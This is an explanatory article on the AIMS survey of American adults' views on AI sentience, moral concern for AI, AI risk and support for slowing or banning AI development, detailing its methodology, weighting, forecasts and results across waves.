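# The AIMS Survey: What Americans Think about AI Sentience, AI Rights and Slowing AI

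## What is the AIMS survey and how does it work?

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a repeated opinion survey of adults in the United States. It asks whether AI systems have minds, how people ought to treat an AI that could suffer, whether governments should ban or slow AI development, and how soon advanced AI will arrive. Sentience here means the capacity to have good and bad experiences. It differs from intelligence, since a chess program can play brilliantly without feeling anything when it wins.

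Sentience Institute, a small research nonprofit, first ran the AIMS survey in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has repeated it since. The main academic paper on the early results, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), describes them as the first nationally representative survey data on sentient AI.

### Who runs it, and why they started

Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak and Jacy Reese Anthis run the main rounds. Jamie Harris helped them design the 2021 questionnaire, and Justin Bullock joined Pauketat and Anthis to write up a separate 2023 round on AI safety.

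The researchers who run the survey work for an organisation that favours rights for sentient AI. In *Introducing Sentience Institute*, Anthis and Anthis (2017) dedicated the new think tank to expanding humanity's "moral circle", the boundary around the beings whose interests people take into account. The institute focused first on farmed animals and added artificial sentience in late 2020. Sentience Institute explained in its summary of 2021 that artificial minds may far outnumber biological ones in the distant future and that hardly any other organisation was working on their inclusion. Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* describes the goal as a society that gives full moral consideration to every sentient being, and counts legal rights among the important means. Readers therefore have reason to look closely at the wording of the survey questions, and to be glad that the team publishes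 its questionnaires, data and analysis code.

The institute wanted baseline data partly because there was little existing research. Before the first round, its staff had reviewed 294 academic works on the moral consideration of artificial entities and found little empirical social science among them. They had also been tracking American attitudes to animal farming since 2017, which gave them a model to copy. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, the report on the first wave, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) listed baseline data first among their goals, so that anyone could later measure whether moral consideration of AI had risen or fallen. They also wanted to compare concern for AI with concern for animals and the environment, to find out which groups of people and which attitudes are associated with concern for AI, and to test their own predictions.

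### The waves

| Round | When | Respondents | Effective sample | Margin of error on a 50% result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 942 | 3.2 points |
| Main 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 | 2.9 points |
| Supplement 2023 | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 1,082 | 3.0 points |
| Main 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 | 3.1 points |
| 2025 wave and supplement | 2025 | No published figure | – | – |

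(The two samples of 1,099 are a coincidence. They are different people, about eighteen months apart.)

The main waves repeat a core set of questions. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports one small wording change between 2021 and 2023. It affected two questions that ask how many years it will take for something to happen. In 2021, respondents typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "already happened", and the team swapped the codes in 2023.

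Supplement 2023 used a different questionnaire from the main survey. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, used it mostly to ask about extinction risk, regulation and large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. When they reused moral questions from the main survey, they usually dropped the word "sentient", so "legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" became "legal rights to robots/AIs". Its results therefore do not continue the series from the main waves, even where the questions look alike.

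The 2024 results came out more than a year after the fieldwork, in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), which compared them with answers from a second group of 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform that many academic studies use. Pauketat (2026) wrote in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute had run another wave and another supplement in 2025, but gave no results. As of August 2026, the survey's home page, Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, listed nothing from 2025, and no results or data from that year appear to be public. The page still linked to version 2 of the dataset, which stops at 2023. The 2024 answers are in version 3, in the Mendeley Data repository.

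AIMS recruits a new sample for each wave, which makes it a repeated cross-section. The authors call it "longitudinal", a word that often describes studies that go back to the same people year after year. If support for a policy rises by five points between AIMS waves, the population has probably shifted, but nobody can tell from the data which people changed their minds. Five people in a hundred may have started supporting the policy, or twenty may have started while fifteen stopped.

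### From recruitment to weighted answers

The AIMS survey recruits respondents through commercial panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires online. Ipsos supplied the 2021 sample, and later rounds drew on Ipsos's iSay panel together with Dynata, Disqo and others. The supplier works to quotas for age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education and income, and stops taking people from a group once it has enough. In 2021, the team had trouble filling some income and education quotas and raised the stopping point for the sample during fieldwork.

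Respondents then read definitions of key terms. "Robots/AIs" are "intelligent entities built by humans", including physical robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs, whether they exist now or may exist later. Sentience is the capacity for "positive and negative experiences", such as happiness and suffering. Someone who agrees that torturing a sentient AI is wrong has therefore just been told that such an AI can suffer. Their answer doesn't show what they think about ChatGPT. Pauketat and colleagues did not define "moral circle" or "welfare" in 2021, and conceded that some people may have misunderstood these terms. In the 2023 supplement, the team deliberately left "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" to respondents' own understanding.

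The order of the questions is partly random. The main survey begins with the questions on moral treatment and those on AI's place in society, in either order. Forecasts come next, then animals and the environment, then psychological traits and demographics. The supplement puts risk and safety before morality to keep the moral questions from influencing the answers on risk.

The survey includes an attention check among its real items. In the supplement, the check begins with a remark about the history of the word "robot" and ends with "If you read this, respond with 'Agree' for this item." People who click through without reading will often get it wrong.

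Most items are statements with six possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, but there is a separate "no opinion" button. Respondents rate AI's mental capacities on a scale from 0 to 100. They answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether sentient AI exists or ever could, and they answer questions about timing with a number of years.

The team then weights the responses using raking, which adjusts how much each respondent counts until the sample matches figures from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey on six traits. Raking adjusts for one trait at a time, such as age and then sex. Each adjustment can slightly upset the earlier matches, so the process repeats until all six traits fit. It does not guarantee that combinations of traits match, such as the number of young women on low incomes in the South, and it cannot correct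 for traits outside these six, such as an interest in technology.

Weighting also costs precision, because when some people count for more, their quirks count for more too. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, and dividing the number of respondents by it gives the effective sample, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. In 2021, with its patchy recruitment, the design effect was 1.308, and 1,232 people were worth only 942. In 2023 it was 1.05, and 1,169 people were worth 1,109. The margin of error on a result of 50%, where it is widest, is then

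1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,109) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points either way. For a truly random sample, a range of that width would contain the population's real figure about 95 times in 100. Comparing two waves adds their errors together. Between Main 2021 and Main 2023, a change in a figure near 50% has to exceed roughly 4.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and that is for a single question considered alone. All of this arithmetic treats panel volunteers as if they were a random draw from the public, so the margins are best read as a minimum.

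The team preregistered its plans for each wave on the Open Science Framework, a public archive. This makes it harder to search dozens of questions for a striking result and then present it as what the team set out to find. The 2021 plan dates from October, and the team updated it in December, during data collection, to account for the change in sampling. The team did not preregister the supplement's analyses of which demographic groups hold which views.

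### Percent agreement and the missing "no opinion"

Most of the headline figures from AIMS are percent agreement, which is the share of respondents who chose "somewhat agree", "agree" or "strongly agree", after excluding those who chose "no opinion".

Many respondents had no opinion on the AI questions. In 2021, the "no opinion" rate averaged between 11% and 18% across the groups of AI questions, compared with 4% for questions about animals and 5% for the environment. The published 2021 figure for support for a worldwide ban on developing sentient AI is 57.68%, but this excludes the 16.86% of respondents who had no opinion, a share that *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) records in a footnote. When they are included, 48% agreed with the ban, 35% disagreed and 17% had no opinion. Supporters still outnumber opponents,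 but they are a majority only among people with an opinion. Excluding people with no opinion also widens the margin of error for this question to about 3.5 points, because fewer responses are counted.

Pollsters can include "not sure" answers when calculating percentages or leave them out. Both methods are valid, but mixing them causes problems. AIMS includes "not sure" answers for its yes-or-no questions, so the 35% who said in 2021 that AI could one day be sentient are 35% of all respondents. When AIMS averages several items into an index, it scores "no opinion" as the midpoint of a seven-point scale, as though it meant "neither agree nor disagree". It uses this method because dropping those respondents would have shrunk the sample and might have skewed it.

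### What the researchers and forecasters expected

Before collecting any data in 2021, the institute's researchers predicted 77 results, giving each a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the real figure. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 62 of the ranges would have contained the real figure, but only 53 did. Of the other 24 results, 18 were above the range and 6 were below it. In general, the public gave sentient AI more moral consideration than the researchers had expected.

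These predictions are a fairly weak benchmark. Four people made them, and only two turned out to have counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. The comparison in the 2021 report uses only those two people's predictions.

A second test used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and unpublished results. Pauketat invited its users to predict five of the figures over two weeks in March 2022, when the data had been collected but not released. Between 30 and 47 people answered each question. The last column below shows the results recalculated with "no opinion" answers included.

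| Statement or question | Median forecast | Published result | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 24.4% | 57.7% | 48% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 14.8% | 37.2% | 32% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues today | 3.7% | 30.3% | 27% |
| AI may be harmful to future generations | 65.7% | 69.2% | 63% |
| AI could ever be sentient ("yes") | 38.6% | 34.8% | 35% |

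The forecasters did well on the last two items but were far off on the first three, where the results fell well outside the middle half of their forecasts. They were asked what percentage of "U.S. adults" agreed, so some may have estimated percentages of the whole sample. That would explain only a little of the error, since even as percentages of the whole sample, support for a ban and support for legal rights were each about twice the forecast. On the same basis, the forecast for harm to future generations goes from slightly too low to slightly too high.

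The forecasters underestimated public support for both the ban and the rights, which is odd because the ban sounds hostile to sentient AI and the rights sound friendly. Perhaps they expected the public to be indifferent to the subject. Or perhaps respondents tended to agree with whatever statements they were shown, which is known as acquiescence bias. Pauketat and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation.

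The team's papers repeatedly describe mind perception and moral concern for AI as "surprisingly high". According to the 2024 report, this means higher than the team's preregistered expectations from 2021. It does not mean that most people agree, or that they care about AI as much as they care about animals. Support for legal rights was 22 points above the Metaculus forecast but was still a minority view.

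## Do Americans think AI is sentient, or soon will be?

About one in six American adults believes that a sentient AI already exists. In 2024, the latest AIMS wave with published results, 17% of respondents said some existing robot or AI was sentient, 45% said none was, and 38% were not sure. The 2023 results were similar, at 18.8%, 42.2% and 39.0%. The survey gave all respondents a definition of sentience, so a "yes" should mean that they believe some machine can already feel something like happiness or suffering.

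Younger people are much more likely than older people to think that a sentient AI already exists. In 2023, 25.6% of the youngest age group (roughly 320 people) thought so, compared with 10.7% of people aged 55 or older (roughly 460). These groups are fairly small, but chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap with a margin of error of about 6 points.

More people think AI could become sentient one day than think it already is. In 2024, 35% thought it could, the same share as in 2021, while 25% thought it impossible and 40% were not sure. If people answered the two questions consistently, about half of those who think sentient AI is possible think it already exists.

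So many people are unsure that the headline figures depend heavily on how the analyst treats unsure responses. The last column of the table below excludes them, as AIMS excludes "no opinion" answers when it calculates percent agreement. The table also includes the second group that Pauketat and colleagues recruited through Prolific in 2024.

| Question (2024) | Sample | Yes | No | Not sure | "Yes" among those who chose yes or no |
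|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentient AI exist? | National | 17% | 45% | 38% | 27% |
| Does a sentient AI exist? | Prolific | 11% | 64% | 25% | 15% |
| Could AI ever be sentient? | National | 35% | 25% | 40% | 58% |
| Could AI ever be sentient? | Prolific | 41% | 25% | 34% | 62% |

Excluding unsure respondents turns the belief that AI could ever be sentient from a minority view into a majority one. A survey that offered only "yes" and "no" would give a third figure, because some unsure respondents would guess, and nobody knows which answer they would choose. The answers also don't distinguish people who have thought hard about consciousness and find the question open from people who had never considered it.

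The Prolific users were more sceptical about existing AI, and far more of them had had a conversation with a robot or AI (64%, against 29% of the national sample). Familiarity alone probably doesn't explain their doubts. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) found that in the national samples from 2021 and 2023, people with more exposure to AI saw more mind in it (a correlation of 0.40).

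### Thinking and feeling

In 2023, respondents rated current robots/AIs on scales from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"), giving them an average of 67.1 for thinking analytically, 53.8 for being rational, 36.8 for experiencing emotions and 36.5 for having feelings.

The scores for emotions and feelings don't show that most people see even a little feeling in machines, although they look high for a public in which fewer than one in five thought any AI sentient. The middle of a slider is a natural choice for someone who has no idea. If everyone who answered "no" on sentience rated feelings at 0, everyone who was unsure chose 50 and everyone who answered "yes" chose 90, the average would be 36.4, almost exactly the published figure.

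In Supplement 2023, a different set of respondents rated large language models such as ChatGPT, and gave them lower scores than "robots/AIs" received in the main survey. The broader term may have raised the scores, because it lets people picture the most lifelike machine they have heard of, and the survey's definition even includes virtual copies of human brains. The word "AI" by itself brings chatbots to mind more often than robots. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% of adults named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, and only 8% named robots or science fiction.

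The rest of the questionnaire may also have made the main AIMS survey's respondents readier to see a mind in AI, because it refers to sentient AI repeatedly, while the supplement mostly omits the word. *Mental Models of Autonomy* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Reading that an AI was sentient raised people's ratings of its thinking as well as its emotions, and had a bigger effect than reading that it was autonomous.

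The supplement added ten capacities to the original four. Some concern independence, such as seeking power, having one's own motivations and deciding one's own goals. Others concern relations with people: friendliness, understanding and upholding human values, and keeping to goals that are safe for humans. The remaining three are self-control, self-awareness and situational awareness. Pauketat and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis on all fourteen, which looks for sets of ratings that rise and fall together. Three sets fitted the data much better than one or two:

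- **Cognitive and relational:** being rational, thinking analytically, friendliness, human values, safe goals, situational awareness and self-control.
- **Self-direction:** seeking power, own motivations and own goals.
- **Feeling:** having feelings and experiencing emotions.

Self-awareness did not fit neatly anywhere. Its loadings, which measure how closely a rating follows each set, were 0.39, 0.38 and 0.25.

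Surprisingly, friendliness had a loading of 0.85 on the set that contains rationality and only 0.02 on the set that contains feelings. People seem to treat a chatbot's friendliness as something it does well, like reasoning, and not as a sign that it feels warmly towards them. The finding that feelings form a separate set is less secure, because "having feelings" and "experiencing emotions" are close to synonyms, so answers about them would tend to correlate in any survey.

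### Five years to sentience, two to AGI

In Main 2023, the median forecast for sentient AI was five years. In the supplement, the median forecast was also five years for human-level AI and for superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human. It was only two years for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term researchers mostly use for a system that can handle about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

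The team left out of these medians everyone who thought the thing in question would never happen. For sentient AI, it also counted people who thought it already existed as answering zero years, as Pauketat and colleagues explain in a note to their 2023 results. Both choices can change the median a great deal. If a quarter of the sample answered "never", matching the share who called sentient AI impossible in 2024, and the 18.8% who believed that a sentient AI already existed all counted as zero, then the other 56% expected sentient AI at some future date. Only about a third of that group would need to have said five years or less for the published median to be five years. If the "never" answers were included and treated as later than any date, the median would fall just past the middle of that group's answers, and so would probably be later.

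Researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean nearly the same thing, so it is odd that respondents' median forecast for AGI was three years sooner. The most likely reason is that the team didn't define either term. Many people had probably never heard the phrase "artificial general intelligence" and may have taken it to mean AI for general use, which ChatGPT was already close to being in the summer of 2023. "Human-level AI" is easier to picture and invites comparison with a whole person, which is a higher standard. Each median also excludes the respondents who think that particular kind of AI will never exist, so the medians cover different groups and don't show how any one respondent ordered the three. People who have to guess a number of years also like round numbers, which may be the only reason the medians for human-level AI and superintelligence are both five.

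The supplement's two-year forecast for AGI ended in mid-2025, but nobody can judge whether it was right because respondents never said what would count as AGI. The five-year forecast for sentient AI ends in spring 2028. It comes with a definition, but checking it would require a way to tell whether a machine can feel.

### The same belief as a probability

Americans are only mildly confident that humans would recognise an AI with subjective experience if somebody built one. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, and the median US adult put the chance at 60%. The paper defines subjective experience as having one's own viewpoint on the world, which can come from perceiving as well as feeling. An AI that saw colours but never enjoyed or suffered anything would meet this definition but not the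 AIMS definition of sentience.

Some respondents gave a probability for each of three dates, and others gave a year for each of three probabilities. Neither group was asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether such an AI existed. The figures below are medians.

| | US adults | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
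| Year by which the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which it reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which it reaches 90% | 2075 | 2100 |
| Chance that it never happens | 25% | 10% |

The 5% is the median respondent's estimate of the chance, whereas the 17% is the share of AIMS respondents who said "yes", so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean more scepticism. Someone who put the chance at 20% would presumably have answered "no" or "not sure" in AIMS. Three quarters of the adults who gave probabilities to Dreksler and colleagues put the chance for 2024 at 25% or less, so at most a quarter thought it more likely than not, which is compatible with AIMS. Dreksler and colleagues also recruited the public through Prolific, so a better comparison is with the 11% who said "yes" in the AIMS Prolific sample.

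The two surveys' results may also differ because of their definitions. Dreksler and colleagues warn that emphasizing pleasure and pain may make people more doubtful that an AI could have experiences, and the AIMS definition mentions little besides happiness and suffering. If they are right, more AIMS respondents would have said that AI is sentient under a broader definition, and the survey's 17% is a somewhat low estimate of belief in AI consciousness of any kind.

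The difference in timing is harder to explain. AIMS respondents expected sentient AI by 2028, while the people who gave years to Dreksler and colleagues put the chance of AI with subjective experience at 50% by 2050. The missing "never" answers can't fully explain the gap, because the second group had no "never" option either. It may matter more that AIMS respondents gave only one guess. They may have named the first date at which sentient AI seemed a real possibility, whereas people who must give years for 10%, 50% and 90% have to spread them out. The median year for 10% was 2030, close to the AIMS forecast.

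The question's format also affected answers within the 2024 survey. Adults asked for probabilities gave a 60% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100, while those asked for years gave 2075 as the year by which the chance would reach 90%. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that it will never happen cannot consistently name a year for 90%, but the second format required one. Dreksler and colleagues consider the year answers less reliable for this reason, although they found no significant difference between the formats in the date at which the chance reaches 50%.

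The public is also more divided than the medians suggest. Asked how likely it is that AI will never have subjective experience, a quarter of adults said 3% or less and a quarter said 70% or more. The researchers' medians for the next decade are close to the public's, so ordinary Americans don't seem unusually credulous. However, only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part.

The public and the researchers differed more on what AI could do without any inner life. Among the public, 68% thought an AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human therapist and 61% thought it would to match a fair judge, compared with 43% and 33% of the researchers. Only 31% of the public thought an AI would need it to hold a convincing online chat, so fluent conversation is not enough to persuade most people that a machine has experiences. An AI that did well as a therapist or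 a judge might persuade more of them, or they might decide that it wasn't really doing the job.

### What people expect of a world with sentient AI

AIMS respondents also say what they think the world would be like if sentient AI became widespread. Pauketat and colleagues analysed the answers of all 2,401 respondents from Main 2021 and Main 2023 to study "world-making", their term for how people produce the future through culture, design, policy and everyday dealings with one another. In their model, people's psychology and their expectations of the future shape each other, and together lead to action, such as campaigns, laws and decisions about what to build. The survey measured psychology and expectations but not action. Each person answered only once, so the data can show which traits go with which expectations but not whether they shape each other.

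Respondents rated six expectations from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The last column gives the share of the variation between people that the statistical model accounted for.

| In this future world | Average rating | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI as research subjects | 3.43 | 15% |
| People exploit AI for its labour | 3.25 | 12% |
| It is important to reduce the share of unhappy AI | 3.05 | 27% |
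| AI welfare is an important social issue | 2.94 | 35% |
| Advocacy for AI rights is necessary | 2.93 | 40% |
| People treat AI cruelly | 2.79 | 22% |

Ratings on all six expectations were higher among people who saw more mind in current AI, liberals, and people with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphise, or see human qualities in things that aren't human. Techno-animism, the belief that artificial beings have spirits, predicted every expectation except the use of AI in research. With other traits held constant, older people gave higher ratings on four of the six, even though they are the least likely to think that a sentient AI exists. The survey year, 2021 or 2023, made no significant difference.

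People who see a mind in AI tend to expect both more cruelty and more concern for AI welfare. Pauketat and colleagues had considered that people might expect sentient AI to be excluded as animals are, and someone who expects that could well expect a movement against it. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers on every scale. All six ratings rose and fell together, and so did the scales for mind perception, anthropomorphism and techno-animism. The scales also overlap in content. In one anthropomorphism item, people rate how far the average robot has consciousness, which is very nearly the belief that the mind perception scale is meant to measure.

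The model performs best on welfare and advocacy, where the words "important" and "necessary" prompt people to say what they value as well as what they expect. It performs worst on exploitation, which is closer to a plain prediction. Fear of AI influenced fewer answers than belief that AI has a mind. People who felt more threatened by AI expected more cruelty towards it and saw less need to campaign for its rights.

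## How do Americans think AI should be treated and controlled?

In the Main 2023 survey, 71.1% of Americans who had an opinion agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, and 61.5% supported a global ban on developing it.

### Concern for AI

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares answers about "sentient robots/AIs" from Main 2023 with answers about "robots/AIs" from Supplement 2023.

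| Statement | Sentient AI (main survey) | All AI (supplement) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| They deserve respect | 71.1% | 55.7% | 15.4 |
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 65.1% | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| I support welfare standards for them | 57.5% | 42.9% | 14.6 |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 55.8% | 53.0% | 2.8 |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 45.2% | 29.7% | 15.5 |
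| They deserve to be in the moral circle | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| I support granting them legal rights | 37.7% | 26.8% | 10.9 |

The differences in the last column may reflect more than the word "sentient", because the two surveys also differed in other ways. Different people answered them, and the questions about AI risk came first in the supplement. People who have just considered whether AI will wipe out humanity may feel less generous towards it. Support for a ban on sentient AI differed by 8 points between the two surveys even though the wording was the same, so the surrounding questions could account for a good part of some of these gaps. Showing each version to a random half of one sample would isolate the effect of the wording.

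Responses to the supplement suggest that the capacity to suffer may matter to people. While 42.9% of respondents supported welfare standards for AI in general, 56.9% agreed that "we must pay more attention to their welfare" if large language models develop the capacity to suffer, and 67.9% agreed that people must not cause them unnecessary suffering. The same people answered all three questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. Differences in wording might, since paying attention to welfare is a smaller commitment than setting standards for it.

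Support for protecting sentient AI tends to fall when protection would require more sacrifice from humans. Of those with an opinion in Main 2023, 77% would protect sentient AI from people who enjoy inflicting pain, and 65.2% supported safeguards in scientific research. Fewer supported a ban on using sentient AI without its consent in medical experiments (49.2%) or for labour (47.9%). Legal rights had the least support, perhaps partly because the phrase is so vague that it could mean either protection from cruelty, which most people favour, or the right to vote.

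People can also agree with a protection without thinking it matters much. In the supplement, 72.4% called AI safety one of the most important issues in the world today, but only 29.8% called AI welfare one of the most important social issues.

Main 2023 also asked how much moral concern people should show for eleven kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 ("less concern") to 5 ("more concern"). Exact digital copies of human brains scored highest (3.43), followed by human-like companion robots (3.34). Video game characters scored lowest (2.46), below virtual avatars (2.63). "Complex language algorithms", the item closest to ChatGPT, scored 2.90.

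Appearance seems to matter a lot. Human-like shop robots (3.11) scored about the same as exact digital copies of animals (3.07), although there would be much more reason to think that a faithful copy of a dog has feelings than that a machine that helps customers does. But the survey didn't explain any of the eleven terms, so some people may have pictured a copy of an animal as little more than an animation.

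### Threat and control

Far more people think AI may be harmful than want to give it rights. In Main 2023, 74.7% agreed that AI may harm future generations, 70.4% that it may harm people in the USA, and 58.7% that it may harm them personally. It is easy to agree that AI "may be harmful," since that could mean anything from lost jobs to catastrophe. But 47.9% also agreed with the supplement's much stronger statement that AI is "likely to cause human extinction."

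Sentience Institute reported that in 2023 only 23% of Americans trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and only 27% trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions.

Every proposal to restrict AI development in 2023 won a majority:

| Proposal | Survey | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ban robot-human hybrids | Main 2023 | 67.8% |
| Ban AI-enhanced humans | Main 2023 | 65.8% |
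| Ban the development of sentient AI | Main 2023 | 61.5% |
| Ban data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | Supplement 2023 | 64.4% |
| Ban artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | Supplement 2023 | 62.9% |
| Public campaigns to slow AI development | Supplement 2023 | 71.3% |
| Government regulation that slows AI development | Supplement 2023 | 71.0% |
| Six-month pause, as its supporters put it | Supplement 2023 | 69.1% |
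| Six-month pause, as its critics put it | Supplement 2023 | 65.9% |

In the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that 66% of the national sample and 57% of Prolific users supported a ban on sentient AI.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The polling firm YouGov found 69% support for the pause with a question that gave the arguments in its favour. The AIMS survey repeated that question and added a version that gave the critics' side, where support was only about three points lower. Unlike the other figures in the table, the pause figures are shares of all respondents, including those who answered "not sure".

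Some of the support for regulation comes from people's tendency to agree with statements. Sentience Institute noted in a post on the survey's lessons for policy that when the supplement reversed the statement to "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", 37% agreed. If everyone had answered consistently, 29% would have agreed. Averaging the results from the two wordings puts support for regulation at about 67%, still a large majority.

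The survey also asked about the pace of AI development without using an agree-or-disagree statement. In response, 48.9% said it was too fast, 30.0% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 18.6% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, as AIMS does when calculating agreement, raises the "too fast" share to 60%, still 11 points below support for regulation that slows AI.

More recent polls have found more unease about the pace of AI development. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported almost the same result from an autumn AP-NORC poll. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten adults in that poll thought keeping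 AI under human control should be a government priority.

### Is it inconsistent to protect sentient AI and ban it?

People can consistently support both a ban on creating sentient AI and protections for any that someone creates anyway. Similarly, many people would outlaw breeding dogs that can barely breathe but would still look after the ones already born.

One argument for a ban is based on concern for AI itself. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", meaning artificial systems with experiences of their own, because it could create new forms of suffering. His proposal helped inspire the ban questions in AIMS. On this reading, someone who supports both a ban and protection wants to avoid creating AI that might suffer, and to keep it from being harmed if it is created anyway.

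Most supporters of a ban on sentient AI probably aren't motivated by worry about AI suffering, though some may be. Bans on robot-human hybrids and AI-enhanced humans were even more popular, and worry about AI suffering is an unlikely reason to support either. Sentience Institute suggests other motives, including general caution, a wish to keep sentience distinctively human, and status quo bias (a preference for things as they are, whether or not a change would help).

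Pauketat and colleagues averaged three questions about banning sentient AI, enhanced humans and hybrids into a "caution" index. In the supplement's correlations, people who scored higher on this index tended to care less about how people treat AI, see AI as more threatening, trust it less and attribute less mind to language models. These correlations also count against the idea that people mainly want bans to spare AI from suffering, since more cautious people should then have cared more about its treatment.

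This may partly be because some people think today's AI feels nothing, and so care little about how people treat "robots/AIs", but want to prevent a future AI that could suffer. But that doesn't as easily explain why people who saw more risk and favoured more bans were also less likely to support a bill of rights for *sentient* AI.

Pauketat and colleagues worry that constant attention to AI risk could make people less willing to give moral consideration to AI that deserves it, and could lead to more suffering and conflict between humans and AI. This may happen because people who see something as an agent, able to do good or harm, tend to see it as less able to suffer, according to psychology research cited by Anthis and colleagues.

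So far there is no evidence of a causal link between fear and concern, as the researchers acknowledge when they call for experiments. People who already see AI as a cold machine may find it more frightening. Fear and concern also don't always move in opposite directions. Prolific users in 2024 scored lower than the national sample on both, and both rose nationally between 2021 and 2023.

The AIMS reports give totals for each statement and correlations between indices, but apparently not the number of people who want both protection and a ban. If everyone had an opinion on both questions, at least 32.6% must have agreed with both respect and a ban, because the 71.1% who agreed on respect and the 61.5% who agreed on a ban add up to 132.6% of the sample. People with no opinion make that minimum lower. For legal rights and the ban, the totals add up to 99.2%, so the overlap could be anywhere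 from zero to 37.7%. Anyone with the public data file could calculate the actual overlap.

### Who wants to slow or ban AI?

People who see AI as dangerous are much more likely to want restrictions, and this perception matters far more than their age, sex or politics. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the supplement to study support for "softer" regulation, which slows AI development, and "stronger" regulation, which bans some of it. It measured support for slowing AI with the statements on campaigns and regulation, including the reversed one, and support for bans with the statements on sentient AI, smarter-than-human AI and large data centres.

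In a statistical model built in three steps, demographics and exposure to AI explained only 6–8% of the differences between people. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI technologies raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's answers are), when a predictor goes up by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same.

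| Predictor | Slowing AI, before adding risk | Bans, before adding risk | Slowing AI, full model | Bans, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | – | – | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |

On the original seven-point scales, people who score 1.6 points higher on perceived risk typically score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and one point higher on support for bans. The effect of trust in AI technologies shrinks by half or more once the model includes perceived risk, probably because people who trust AI see less danger in it.

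The link between perceived risk and support for bans may be somewhat inflated. Agreeing with any of the risk or ban statements means expressing worry or supporting restriction, so someone who tends to agree with everything would score high on both measures. The slowdown measure includes a reversed statement, which partly offsets the effect of that tendency, and its link with risk is weaker.

Bullock and colleagues say that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but their government trust index has almost no simple correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). The positive effect appears only when the model compares people who have similar trust in companies and in AI. People who trust government also tend to trust AI and AI companies, and that trust goes with less support for regulation. Two of the three questions in the index also ask whether governments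 have the power to regulate AI, which a person can believe without trusting them. The finding may mostly be that people support regulation when they think it could work.

The public doesn't seem to distinguish sharply between slowing AI and banning it. Support for the two was correlated at 0.64, and average support was almost identical, at 4.79 and 4.71 out of 7. Before the model included trust and risk, older people and women were somewhat more likely to support both. Conservatives were more likely to support bans but no more or less likely to support a slowdown.

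### Slow it or stop it?

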